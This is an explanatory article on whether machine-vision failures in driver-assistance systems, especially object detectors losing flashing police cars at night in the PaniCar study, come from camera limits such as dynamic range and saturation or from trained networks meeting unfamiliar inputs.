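# Whether Better Cameras Would Fix Machine Vision Failures on Unusual Inputs

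## How a camera and a trained network detect an object

Machine vision uses cameras and computer programs to recognise what is in a scene. Driver-assistance systems, which warn, steer or brake on a driver's behalf, rely on it heavily. *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection* (Bar-Shalom, Philipp and Kishon, 2025) describes cameras as the primary sensing technology at every level of automated driving, partly because they are cheap. Driver-assistance systems sometimes fail on sights that human drivers handle easily. Some people attribute these failures to the camera, and others to the program that interprets its pictures.

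A police car is stopped in a traffic lane at night with its roof lights flashing. Another car, with driver assistance switched on and a camera behind its windscreen, approaches from behind. An attentive driver would recognise the police car and slow down, but the system may do nothing. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025), a study of how flashing lights affect detection, cites 16 documented crashes of Teslas on Autopilot into parked emergency vehicles. Would a better camera have prevented such a failure?

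Whether a better camera would help depends on which part of the system misses the police car. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides an autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. The camera belongs to the sense stage. The trained network belongs to the understand stage and receives only what the camera has recorded.

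### From the flashing lamp to a picture

Light from the lamps and the car's bodywork first passes through the windscreen and the lens, which both scatter some of it. Lens flare is scattered light from a bright source that spreads over other parts of the image. Here it can make the dark bodywork below the lamps look hazy. In one video frame from a white paper by IEEE (2018), a professional body for engineers, sunlight on a dusty windscreen nearly hides the car ahead. A few milliseconds later, the windscreen enters the shade of a tunnel and the same car is clearly visible.

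The aperture, an opening in the lens, controls how much light gets through. A wider aperture brightens the picture but keeps a narrower range of distances in focus.

Behind the lens sits the sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025), in *JOCA*, model the value of each pixel with a short equation:

I = E × G × φ

Here φ is the light arriving at the pixel, E is the exposure time and G is the gain, the factor by which the camera amplifies the signal. The shutter speed sets E, and the ISO setting controls sensitivity, which corresponds to G. A long exposure blurs anything that moves, and a high gain amplifies noise along with the signal.

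The equation holds only up to a maximum pixel value, which is 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image. A pixel that receives more light than it can record is saturated, and the detail there is lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the police car's door gives a value of 4 and the lamp would give 2,000 if there were no limit. The camera records 4 and 255. An exposure ten times longer raises the door to a usable 40, but it also saturates every patch that previously read above 25, which may include much of the glow around the lamp. An exposure ten times shorter lowers the lamp to 200 and the door to 0.4, which rounds to black. In *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Contreras, Monroy and Bacca (2025) found that the detector YOLOv10 did much worse on saturated images than on images that preserved the full range of brightness.

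That span is the dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and darkest light that a sensor can record in one image. Engineers usually state it in decibels, where every 20 decibels multiply the ratio by ten. The lamp and the door in the example differ by a factor of 500, or about 54 decibels, and an 8-bit image covers about 48. Specialised car sensors cover far more. IEEE discusses one that reaches 144 decibels, or 120 decibels (a ratio of a million to one) in a mode with less noise. Saturation sets the upper end of the range and noise sets the lower end, as the test-equipment maker Image Engineering explains. Flare, or stray light, complicates the lower end because it brightens a dark patch and so improves its signal-to-noise ratio, even as it washes out the contrast that makes an object visible. The industry's test standard therefore measures contrast against noise instead.

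Most cameras set the exposure automatically, using the current frame to choose the setting for the next. *Pixel-wise Exposure for Highly Robust In-Vehicle Remote-PPG* (2026) notes that conventional auto exposure produces a single setting for the whole frame. That setting cannot suit both the lamp and the door. When the lamp flashes, the camera may choose a setting while the lamp is lit and apply it when the lamp is dark. LED lamps also pulse hundreds of times a second, too fast for people to notice, and IEEE warns that this flicker can make auto exposure oscillate, so that the whole picture brightens and darkens.

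An image signal processor turns the sensor's raw data into an ordinary picture. *AdaptiveISP* (2024) lists its usual steps, including noise removal, colour correction, sharpening and tone mapping. Tone mapping compresses the range of brightness so that detail shows in both bright and dark areas, but it also brightens anything else in the dark areas. Reflections inside the lens produce faint ghost copies of headlights, and an IEEE paper reports that tone mapping can amplify them until a picture shows two or three pairs of headlights where the road has one. The paper adds that a sensor with more dynamic range makes this worse, so better hardware does not always help. Later stages cannot reverse the tone mapping because the original readings are gone.

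### From the picture to the brakes

The finished picture goes to the object detector, a trained network that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a label and a confidence score from 0 to 1. For a simpler network that only names what a picture shows, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, write the score as

confidence = max over classes c of softmax(f(x))_c

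where x is the image and f(x) is a list of numbers, one for each class the network knows. The softmax function raises e to the power of each number and divides by the total, which makes the results positive and makes them add up to 1. If the network produces 2 for "car", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "bus", softmax turns these into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the confidence is 0.67. Detectors attach a comparable score to each box.

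This arithmetic does not compare 0.67 with how often such answers are right, so the score is not a measured probability. The shares add up to 1 even when the picture shows something that isn't on any of the network's lists.

The system ignores every box whose score is below a chosen detection threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a police car that scores 0.9 between flashes and 0.3 during them drops out of the system's list of objects several times in a few seconds. A lower threshold would keep it on the list but would also produce more boxes around things that are not there. These false boxes can make a car brake hard for no reason, which is also dangerous.

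Some systems add a tracker, which links the boxes from successive frames into a path for each object. The tracker works from the detector's boxes, so if the detector misses an object in several frames in a row, the object's path can break or never form. A decision layer then uses the paths to choose whether to brake or steer. If the police car has no path, the car can hit it even when the decision layer's rules are sound. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 28 metres for each second that an object is missing.

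### What the detector learns, and what its tests measure

Engineers train a detector on labelled images rather than writing down what a car looks like. In each image, people, or the software that generated it, have marked each object with a box and a name. The network uses its current weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, to predict boxes and labels for an image. A formula called the loss measures how far these predictions are from the marked boxes and names, and the training program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Because the loss is calculated only from images in the collection, after many rounds the weights encode whatever patterns of edge, colour and brightness went with the labels in those images.

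Developers then test the network on images they held back from training. Bar-Shalom and colleagues at General Motors randomly split about 41,000 computer-generated road scenes into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. A random split makes the test images about as similar to the training images as the training images are to one another. The score is therefore a fair estimate of how the detector will do on more images of the same kind, but little evidence of how it will do on any other kind. This practice assumes that the images in training, testing and use all come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of scenes in the same proportions. Hodge and colleagues call this the "closed-world assumption".

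The General Motors researchers added the noise that comes with high camera gain, and detection hardly suffered up to 40 decibels of gain, declining only at 48. But they had trained a separate network for every combination of aperture and gain (80 networks, counting repeat runs), so each was tested on the same level of noise it had been trained on. The result therefore doesn't show how a network trained on clean pictures would cope with noisy ones, which is what matters for a car driving into conditions its makers did not photograph.

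Hodge and colleagues distinguish the conditions in which a system is meant to be safe from the smaller set of conditions its training has covered. They give the example of a rare traffic sign that appears in only a few training images. A police car with flashing lights at night may be another example. Police cars are an ordinary part of the roads on which manufacturers expect their systems to work, but BDD100K, a widely used collection of 100,000 driving images, lacks pictures of active emergency lights at night, according to Feldman and colleagues.

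### Familiar objects that look different, and objects that are new

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. An input unlike the training data is out-of-distribution, or OOD. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the standard survey of the field, distinguishes two general types of distribution shift.

In a covariate shift, the objects are familiar but their appearance has changed. The distribution of images p(x) changes, while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a network trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. In a semantic shift, the images contain something the network has no class for. For example, a traffic-sign detector developed for Europe would face a semantic shift in China whenever a sign had no European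 counterpart.

After a covariate shift, the right answer is still on the network's list, and the network should give it. After a semantic shift, every answer on the list is wrong, and the survey advises that the model make no prediction, though a car must still avoid the object. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes, so a single input can be unusual in both ways.

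The flashing police car is mostly a covariate shift for a detector that only has to output "car", because it is the same object with altered colour and contrast. A stationary vehicle in a live lane with officers on foot around it is closer to a new situation for the decision layer. A better camera might make the altered image more like the training images, but it cannot add a class that the training data never contained.

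### Two answers and two comparisons

One explanation for failures on unusual inputs is that the lens, sensor, exposure and processing lose or distort information the network needs, so better hardware would remove the failures. Another is that a trained network is unreliable on inputs unlike its training data, whatever the camera.

An experimenter can help separate these answers by changing the camera while keeping the same network, or by changing the network while keeping the same images. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) made both comparisons on the same material in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They showed pictures on a screen in a dark room, photographed them with a real camera under many settings, and used various networks to identify their contents. The networks included ResNet-50, which is fairly small at 26 million weights, and DINOv2-g, which has 1.1 billion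 and was trained on a far larger collection of images. In a follow-up, Baek, Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with objects that give off no light of their own.

| Scene | Network | Correct with auto exposure | Correct with settings chosen for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures on a lit screen | ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 80.1% |
| Pictures on a lit screen | DINOv2-g | 84.3% | 94.2% |
| Non-luminous objects | ResNet-50 | 17.6% | 43.3% |
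| Non-luminous objects | DINOv2-g | 62.8% | 82.9% |

On the lit screen, changing the camera settings raised ResNet-50's accuracy by about 48 percentage points, while replacing the network raised accuracy by about 52 points on the unchanged auto-exposure images. With non-luminous objects, replacing the network helped considerably more than changing the camera settings (45 points compared with 26), but the camera settings in the two experiments are not quite comparable. In the screen experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to pick the best setting afterwards. In the follow-up, the system took several shots of each scene and kept the one on which the network's confidence was highest. Both experiments used still scenes and required the network only to name the object, which is easier than finding a car in moving traffic.

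If a new camera setting fixes a failure, the old picture may have lacked the necessary detail, or it may have held the detail in a form the network had not learned to use. The 2024 experiment gives some support to the second explanation, because some of the settings that worked best for the networks produced pictures so light that people struggled to see what was in them. If a different network succeeds on the same image file, the file must have contained the necessary information. If every network fails, the file may no longer contain enough information, or nobody may have trained the right network yet. In the first case, even an ideal method would make errors at some minimum rate, known as the Bayes error.

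People arguing about these failures also cite a "fundamental limit", which can refer to light that the camera never recorded, to current training methods, or to a mathematical result about any system that learns from examples. Evidence for one kind of limit is not evidence for the others.

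## What flashing emergency lights do to object detectors

Feldman, Shams and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, Fujitsu and the University of California, Irvine, tested how object detectors respond to flashing police cars. When a car's emergency lights flash, a detector's confidence score for that car rises and falls, and can drop below the detection threshold. The researchers called this effect EpileptiCar when they released their first results in 2024, and PaniCar when they extended them in 2025. They varied the camera, the detector, the lights and the surroundings, then tried to stop the fluctuations with software alone.

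### Eight cameras and four detectors

The team mounted a blue emergency light from Amazon on a car's roof and filmed the car for 60 seconds, with the light off for the first half and on for the second. They filmed with a Samsung phone and the cameras of seven driver-assistance systems. One system was a Tesla Model 3's, and another came from a company that the researchers call only "manufacturer C". The other five were add-on products sold online by HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing. The 2024 version used those five and the phone and, as IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars Confused by Flashing Emergency Lights, Study Finds* pointed out, involved no Teslas.

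The researchers then split each recording into frames and ran four freely available detectors on every frame: YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. These are standard designs from 2015 to 2018, although the paper names a 2024 version, YOLOv9, in one passage and the older YOLOv3 elsewhere. The researchers used only video from the cameras in the Tesla and the other products, and did not test the products' own software.

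SSD's scores were fairly steady on footage from most of the cameras when the lamp was off, but they dipped below 0.4 when it was on, both for the driver-assistance cameras and for the phone. The other three detectors' scores swung in the same way, by different amounts. Every camera and detector was affected. An unaffected camera would have been good evidence for better hardware, and an unaffected detector would have been good evidence for better training. But five of the seven systems were add-on products, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best cameras a carmaker could fit.

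In the starkest example, from the Tesla camera, SSD scored the car at 0.98 in a frame with the lamp off and at 0.03 in a frame with the lamp on. No usable threshold would keep a box that scores 0.03. The researchers picked the second frame because its score was so low, so it shows an extreme drop rather than a typical one.

They also compared the amounts of red, green and blue in the car's pixels in the two frames, found a clear difference, and concluded that the altered colours change the score. Two frames cannot establish this, because the lamp also washes out edges, hides parts of the bodywork and may disturb the automatic exposure. Any of these could lower the score alongside the colour change or instead of it. One way to test the colour explanation alone would be to digitally tint a lamp-off frame, change nothing else, and see whether the score falls.

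### The score follows the lamp

The timing of the swings is stronger evidence linking them to the lamp. The researchers applied a Fourier transform, which measures the strength of each regular cycle in a signal, to each detector's scores over time. In footage from the AZDOME camera, the scores from all four detectors had a peak near 1.3 hertz (cycles a second) while the lamp flashed, and no such peak while it was off. The researchers then pointed a photodiode, which turns light into a voltage without an image processor or network, at the lamp, and its signal also had a peak near 1.3 hertz. Faster R-CNN's scores had the same peak for white, silver, yellow and red cars.

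The match rules out some accidental causes. If the swings came from a fast flicker in the lamp interacting with the camera's frame rate, for instance, the photodiode would not have picked up the same slow cycle. But the match doesn't show whether the problem lies in the camera or the network, because the score would dip 1.3 times a second in either case. Each flash could destroy detail that any detector would need, or it could preserve the detail but make a familiar car look unfamiliar.

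One cycle at this rate lasts about 0.77 seconds, which is realistic for an emergency vehicle. *Effects of Emergency Vehicle Lighting Characteristics on Driver Perception and Behavior* (Bullough, 2021) describes a pattern typical of many fire trucks in which a burst of pulses repeats 75 times a minute, or once every 0.8 seconds.

Some lamps disrupted detection far more than others. Feldman's team filmed two lamp units, one blue and one red and blue, each in seven flash patterns, and counted the frames in which each detector's score stayed above a given threshold. The blue unit had very little effect on Faster R-CNN, which still found the car in 90% of frames at a demanding threshold of 0.9. Under the red and blue unit, about 20% of the detector's scores were below 0.4, so a system with a threshold of 0.4 would have missed the car in about one frame in five.

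Colour is probably not the reason for the difference. In a separate test with blue, yellow and red lamps, every colour widened the swings considerably, and the researchers concluded that colour did not matter. The difference could instead come from the unit's brightness, shape or flash pattern, but comparing two shop-bought products cannot separate these. Flashing lights also do not always disrupt detection, since the blue unit would hardly have affected a system using Faster R-CNN with an ordinary threshold.

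### Why a tracker did not fill the gaps

A tracker might keep following a car through frames where its detection score drops. Feldman's team tested this by running three widely used trackers, OC-SORT, DeepSORT and ByteTrack, on Faster R-CNN's boxes from the AZDOME video. The scores rose and fell much as they had without a tracker.

The slow flash may be part of the explanation. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small computers, includes a rule for what its developers call "detector flicker", in which an object's score drops below the threshold for a frame or two although the object is still visible. The rule keeps the object on the list for at most two missed frames in a row, because a longer allowance would let the system go on reporting objects that have gone. In the fire-truck pattern that Bullough describes, each burst of pulses lasts about 0.4 seconds, or about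 12 frames at 30 frames a second. If the score stays low for the whole burst, the rule keeps the object on the list for only the first two of those frames.

The tracker test also has weaknesses. The researchers plotted confidence scores, which trackers are not meant to raise. Counting the frames in which each tracker kept tracking the car would have been more informative. The video also showed the blue lamp, which rarely pushed Faster R-CNN below ordinary thresholds in the pattern tests, so the trackers may have had few gaps in detection to fill. It is reasonable to conclude that these trackers do not stop the swings in confidence, but the test does not show how often a system using them would lose track of the car.

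### Darkness and distance

To measure the effect of surrounding light, the team placed the phone five metres from a grey Ford Fiesta and filmed the car every 15 minutes as daylight faded, with the lamp on and with it off. All four detectors kept scoring high in daylight with the lamp flashing and in the dark with the lamp off. Scores fell only when the lamp flashed in the dark. Faster R-CNN's lowest score with the lamp on was 0.95 in the brightest conditions and 0.59 in complete darkness.

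The result fits the camera explanation fairly well, since a lamp contrasts most with the bodywork around it when nothing else lights the car. It also fits the other explanation, because the training collections lack pictures of active emergency lights at night. Even the worst frame's score of 0.59 would pass a threshold of 0.5, so with this detector, distance and lamp, the car would still be detected, though weakly.

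Darkness can also impair detection without any emergency lights. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, a 2026 comparison of driving conditions, reports much larger losses than the Fiesta test. Two sizes of the newer detector YOLOv8, both trained on clear daytime scenes, lost 58% and 53% of their mAP50 score at night. This score rises when a detector finds the marked objects with boxes in roughly the right place and falls when it draws false ones. The Fiesta filled 42% of the picture, which makes it about as easy a target as a detector gets, while an ordinary road scene contains many small and distant objects.

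The team filmed the Fiesta from 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 metres, and Faster R-CNN's average score was highest at 10. Closer in, the researchers write, the lamp saturated much of the image. Farther away, its glow hid the car, which filled only 0.9% of the frame at 30 metres. In the worst frames at 3 and 30 metres, the detector missed the car. The swings in score also appeared from all five angles the team tried.

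Even the longest of these distances is short for a fast road. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour needs about 40 to 50 metres of hard braking to stop, so a system that first recognises the police car at 30 metres does so too late. The decline between 10 and 30 metres suggests that detection could be worse in the frames that matter most for braking than in the main experiments. It could also be better, if a distant lamp spreads its glow over less of the picture. Feldman and colleagues would need footage from 50 to 150 metres to find out.

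### Shutter speed, ISO and frame rate

Three tests of the camera's settings gave the most puzzling results. They bear directly on whether better capture would help, because only the settings changed. The team again filmed the Fiesta in the dark from five metres with the phone and scored the frames with Faster R-CNN.

| Setting | Values tried | Effect on the swings with the lamp on |
|---|---|---|
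| Shutter speed | ten, from 1/500 to 1/30 of a second | larger at slower speeds |
| ISO | seven, from 300 to 3,200 | smaller at higher values |
| Frame rate | 24, 30, 60 and 120 frames a second | no change |

A slower shutter and a higher ISO both brighten the picture, and according to the pixel equation, they should do so in the same way. The slowest shutter in the test let in about 17 times as much light as the fastest, and the highest ISO amplified the signal about 11 times as much as the lowest.

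Saturation alone cannot explain the swings. If it were the only cause, a slower shutter and a higher ISO would both make them worse, because both brighten the picture and saturate more of the car. The slower shutter did make them worse, but the higher ISO reduced them.

A higher ISO helped, but a slower shutter did not, although both brighten the dark door. Too little light on the bodywork, rather than too much from the lamp, would therefore explain only the first result.

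The phone's automatic exposure may have affected the results. Feldman and colleagues report which setting they changed in each test, but not whether they locked the others. If exposure time was automatic, the phone would have shortened it when the ISO was raised, to keep the picture at a normal brightness. Both results would then show that the swings were smallest when the exposure was short. The frame-rate test counts somewhat against this idea, because the swings were the same at 24 and 120 frames a second. An exposure can last at most 1/120 of a second at the higher rate but five times as long at the lower one, and a phone on automatic exposure in the dark would probably have used the extra time.

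The phone's image signal processor could also have contributed to the trend, because it may reduce noise and compress brightness differently at different ISO values. The detector received the processed video, not the raw data. The team also measured each swing as the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a 30-second clip, so a single odd frame can widen it. Odd frames are unlikely to produce a steady trend across ten shutter speeds by chance, but they make each individual value less reliable.

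Saturation could still be one cause among several, and the researchers use it to explain the three-metre footage. An experiment could settle whether it is a cause by locking every setting but one, saving the raw data, counting the saturated pixels on the car in each frame, and checking whether the score falls as the count rises. For now, the tests support only the conclusion that, with one scene and one network, how the camera took the picture changed how stable the detection was.

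Flashing lamps can also cause problems for cameras with more dynamic range, which are the obvious remedy to try. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) found in *Lights, Camera, Attack* that when a camera merges several exposures into one image, pulsed light can darken or wash out that image before it reaches a detector.

### Caracetamol: repairing the picture, the network or both

Feldman's team named their remedy Caracetamol, after the painkiller paracetamol. It is software only, because they wanted it to run on single-camera cars already on the road. In the 2025 version, the original detector runs on each unaltered frame. Separately, a denoiser removes the emergency lamp's glare from the frame, and a retrained copy of the detector runs on the result. The system then combines the two sets of boxes, so it keeps every object the original detector would have found.

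The retraining required night images of flashing lamps, so the researchers added artificial lamps to about 27,500 dark images from BDD100K. They did this in two ways. The cruder way was a short script that placed a soft red or blue glow with a white centre at a random spot. The other used CycleGAN, a method in which networks learn to convert images from one collection into the style of another without matched pairs. The team trained it on about 1,000 ordinary driving images and 1,000 frames of emergency vehicles from YouTube. This produced one network that adds lamp glare and another that removes it, which became the flare remover.

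They tested on real footage of emergency vehicles from a collection of 243 YouTube videos. They tried the retrained detector and the flare remover both separately and together, so their results help show which repair was responsible for the improvement. The table gives the average confidence for detectors retrained on the script's images, with the share of scores above 0.5 in brackets.

| Detector | Original | Retrained only | Flare remover only | Both |
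|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 (71%) | 0.80 (91%) | 0.63 (71%) | 0.81 (95%) |
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 (51%) | 0.54 (89%) | 0.48 (46%) | 0.71 (100%) |
| SSD | 0.49 (47%) | 0.40 (27%) | 0.46 (39%) | 0.56 (56%) |

Retraining accounted for nearly all of Faster R-CNN's improvement. It raised the average score from 0.63 to 0.80 on the same footage, and the flare remover added only 0.01 to that. The recorded images must have contained enough information about the car for a better-trained version of the same network to score it higher, which is the study's clearest evidence that the camera was not the whole problem.

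For YOLOv3, by contrast, retraining alone raised the average score only slightly, cleaning the images alone lowered it slightly, and doing both raised it from 0.50 to 0.71. Retraining alone changed the distribution of scores much more than the average. The share above 0.5 rose from 51% to 89%, while the share above 0.7 fell from 33% to 1%, with most scores between 0.5 and 0.6. After retraining, a system with a threshold of 0.5 would have detected the car in far more frames, but one with a threshold of 0.7 would have missed it in almost all of them. Even with both repairs, only 7% of scores were above 0.8, compared with 24% for the original detector. Whether the repair is an improvement depends on the threshold, which engineers would have to choose again after retraining.

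Retraining made SSD worse. Both repairs together brought it to 0.56, a small gain, and the researchers left the problem for later work. Their main results, a 0.20 rise in average confidence and a 0.33 fall in the range of the swings, cover only YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN.

YOLOv3's gain also came without any change in the hardware. The flare remover is software that works on the recorded file, so it cannot recover light that the sensor failed to record. It can rearrange what is in the picture or fill in what its training makes likely, which could include a plausible piece of car where the picture holds none. Cleaner pictures did help YOLOv3 once it had learned to use them, but these tests don't show how much a better camera would have helped on the same scenes, because the team never tried one.

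The original detectors learned from COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs, while the retrained versions also learned from 100,000 driving images, about a quarter of them dark scenes with artificial lamps. The team did not test a detector retrained on the same driving images without the lamps, which makes the retraining result harder to interpret. Some of Faster R-CNN's gain may come from training on night-time road scenes rather than on flashing lights. Either way, the network improved without a better camera, but the two explanations call for different training data.

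The other gap concerns the artificial lamps. The combined repair improved YOLOv3 by 0.21 when trained with the script's images, but with the CycleGAN images it left YOLOv3 at 0.48, below where it began. The reason is not obvious, since one would expect the script's cruder pictures to teach less. *Breaking Spatial Uniformity* (2026), a paper on flare removal, warns that simply adding flare to a clean picture cannot reproduce the saturation and scattering that several strong lights cause in a real lens. Perhaps the flare remover leaves smooth traces that happen to resemble the script's glows, but that is a guess. Feldman and colleagues expect that real night images of emergency vehicles would work better than either set.

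### Does removing flare help?

The team also tried four existing flare removers on the YouTube footage, without retraining the detectors. None of them helped much. Faster R-CNN averaged 0.63 on untouched frames and between 0.44 and 0.59 on cleaned ones. YOLOv3 averaged 0.50 on untouched frames, 0.51 with the best remover and 0.30 with the worst. Three of the four removers were also too slow to keep up with a camera running at 30 frames a second, which delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds. They took about 70 to 167 milliseconds a frame on the slower of two graphics cards.

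Developers of newer flare removers report better results. *DFDNet* (2025) found that its cleaned pictures markedly improved night-time detection by YOLOv11, a much newer detector than YOLOv3. *LightsOut* (2025) also reports gains with YOLOv11, mainly for objects in areas flare had covered. In examples from *FlareX* (2025), a detector missed bicycles and motorcycles behind flare but found them after a program removed the flare.

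These findings conflict less than they seem to. The newer papers illustrate detection with selected pictures, which can show that removing flare sometimes lets a detector find an object it had missed, but not how often it helps or harms. The flare in these papers also comes from general scenes rather than from the lights on a police car's roof. *LightsOut* lists pictures with large areas of flare among its main failures, and a bright lamp on a nearby car at night produces such flare. *DFDNet* sometimes erases small light sources by mistake, which on a road might include the tail light of the car ahead.

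The effect of preprocessing also depends on which network receives the result. *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection* (2026) brightened dark pictures before passing them to four detectors. At night this helped two recent ones, RT-DETR and YOLOv12n, but hurt Faster R-CNN except in the deepest darkness. At dusk it hurt all four, by 16% to 31%. A picture that looks better to a person can be further from what a particular network learned to use. Caracetamol's flare remover did nothing for Faster R-CNN and slightly lowered the scores of the other two original detectors, so there is little reason to expect that a camera maker could fix these detectors just by making pictures look better.

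### From confidence scores to the road

All of these results measure confidence rather than accuracy. A detector that gave every patch of road a score of 0.9 would have high average scores in the tables above. To show that retraining had improved detection, the researchers would also need to count the false boxes, which might appear wherever a red or blue light shone. This is a real risk because the script put its glows in random places across thousands of pictures. Caracetamol also keeps all the boxes from the original detector and adds those from the retrained one, so it can find more cars than the original alone but cannot produce fewer false alarms.

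With the flare remover running first, YOLOv3 took 26 milliseconds per frame on the slower graphics card and Faster R-CNN took 37. Those timings include the flare remover and one detector, but the full system runs two detectors. Carmakers use their own chips, so they would have to measure the delay again.

The companies would also have to run their own detectors, which nobody outside them has done. Feldman's team analysed video from a Tesla's camera with SSD, not Tesla's own network, and a company that has collected night footage from its customers may or may not have trained the weakness away. The closest public tests of complete systems involve no flashing lamps. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) describes night tests in which cars had to brake for a dummy pedestrian. They avoided it in 60% of tests in 2025, up from none in 2019. When the dummy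 wore reflective clothing at night, some cars did better and others failed to detect it at all. Because commercial systems differ this much, results from four open detectors are a poor guide to what any given car will do.

On the website for the 2024 version, Feldman and colleagues ask whether the effect could explain the crashes of Teslas into parked emergency vehicles and answer, "We do not know." They had no access to Tesla's detectors or its footage of the crashes, and the cars carried other sensors besides cameras. The problem on the road extends beyond one company. Shepardson (2026), in *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, U.S. says*, reports that in July 2026 the head of the US road-safety regulator told makers of driverless cars that their vehicles had failed to respond to flashing lights and other basic signals at emergency scenes, which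 he called a "functional insufficiency". Feldman and colleagues add that the safety problem becomes a security problem if someone deliberately places such a lamp near a road.

Most discussions of these failures compare the systems with people. David Doria, an engineering director at the car-parts maker Magna, said the study showed that automated systems are "still far from the level of a human", as quoted in The Autopian's *Flashing Lights Can Also Cause Cars To Have ‘Digital Epileptic Seizures’*. That is plausible, but Feldman's team did not show the frames to any people, so the study did not compare the systems with humans.

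Other experiments suggest that flashing lights also make parts of the scene harder for people to see. Bullough had 20 volunteers drive past flashing lights on a closed course at night. They found the lights easy to see, but brighter lights caused more glare. Earlier work that he reviews found that brighter lights also made people standing near the vehicle harder to spot. Bullough, Skinner and Rea (2019), in *Impacts of Flashing Emergency Lights and Vehicle-Mounted Illumination on Driver Visibility*, asked participants to locate the figure of a police officer beside a model vehicle with flashing lights. Their success depended on the intensity of the lights but not on the colour, which also made no difference to Faster R-CNN. A little steady white light at the side of the vehicle helped considerably.

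*Advance Warning* reports that drivers on Bullough's course saw a firefighter's silhouette from farthest away when the lights were bright and the vehicle had no markings, and from the shortest distance when the lights were bright and the markings were highly reflective. Human drivers, like object detectors, lose detail near a flashing lamp. Their advantage may be that they know what the lamp means and slow down before they can make out the vehicle beneath it.

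A detector can learn to use the lamp in a similar way. For *A 360° Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection*, Vacalebri-Lloret, Banchero and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,000 images of European emergency vehicles and marked only the lit blue lamps. They compared older detectors with newer ones, including YOLOv10 and RT-DETR, and improved RT-DETR by adding a component that emphasises blue areas. The modified RT-DETR found 94% of the lit lamps in the test images and detected lamps up to 70 metres away in road trials. The researchers did not measure the score for the car itself, so this does not repeat the PaniCar experiment on newer detectors. But a decision layer could start braking for a lit blue lamp 70 metres ahead even without a box around the whole car.

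## The case that the camera is at fault

Baek and colleagues open their 2024 study of camera settings by pointing out that people who see poorly put on glasses rather than retrain their brains to interpret a blurred image. In their view, research on machine vision has concentrated on the trained network, which corresponds to the brain, and has neglected the camera, which corresponds to the eyes. As a result, a developer may use a lot of data and computing power to teach a network to cope with pictures that a well-controlled camera would never have taken.

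If a flashing lamp pushes the brightness of a police car's bodywork outside the range the camera's sensor can record, no later processing can recover the lost detail. A network may still infer the car's presence from the rest of the picture.

### A lamp and a door in one picture

The dynamic range of a scene in decibels is

range = 20 × log10(brightest ÷ darkest)

Suppose the lamp is 100,000 times brighter than a dark door panel below it. A brightness ratio in decibels is 20 times its base-10 logarithm, so the scene spans 100 decibels. *Neural Auto-Exposure for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection* (Onzon, Mannan and Heide, 2021) puts the range of a conventional sensor at about 60 to 70 decibels in a single exposure. At 70 decibels, the brightest light the sensor can record is about 3,200 times the darkest. An exposure short enough to keep the lamp from saturating leaves the door about 30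 times too dim to rise above the noise. Lengthening the exposure enough to bring the door up to the noise level makes the lamp about 30 times too bright, and any exposure in between saturates the lamp while leaving the door below the noise.

A 120-decibel sensor can keep the lamp just below saturation and still record the door at ten times the noise level, which gives a grainy but usable image of the door.

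The human eye can distinguish a brightness range of about 60 decibels in very bright conditions and about 120 in dimmer ones, according to Onzon and colleagues. A driver at night may therefore see the door partly because the eye has a wider range than a conventional sensor, not only because people understand roads better than networks do.

The specialised sensors in cars and robots cover a dynamic range of about 120 to 140 decibels. A typical outdoor scene spans about 120, but Onzon, Bömer and colleagues (2024) report in *Neural Exposure Fusion for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection* that scenes such as a tunnel exit or a road facing the sun can reach 180.

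### Several exposures, and lamps that pulse

Most high-dynamic-range (HDR) sensors gain their range by combining exposures. A short exposure records the lamp, a long one records the door, and the camera merges them pixel by pixel:

I_HDR = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

Each R is the reading from one exposure, and each w is its weight, which is zero where the reading is saturated and usually larger where there is less noise. The lamp's pixels therefore come from the short exposure, and the door's come mostly from the long one.

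Some sensors take the exposures one after another. If they start 10 milliseconds apart, a car crossing the view at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 14 centimetres between them, and the merged picture can show smeared or doubled edges. Other sensors reduce this problem by dividing each pixel into two parts with different sensitivities, but Onzon and colleagues point out that special pixel designs leave less area for collecting light, lower the resolution and raise the price.

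Contreras and colleagues propose a modulo sensor for driving that needs only one exposure. When a pixel is full, it starts again from zero instead of saturating. In an 8-bit image, a pixel showing a lamp with a true value of 2,000 would wrap around seven times and record 208, and software would then work out the number of wraps. The detector YOLOv10 did about as well on the recovered images as on HDR images.

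LED lamps pulse rapidly, which is separate from the slow flash of an emergency light and makes it harder to choose exposure times. Suppose an LED traffic signal pulses 200 times a second and is lit for 1 millisecond of each 5-millisecond cycle. An exposure of half a millisecond will miss the lit part completely about 70% of the time, and the signal will look switched off.

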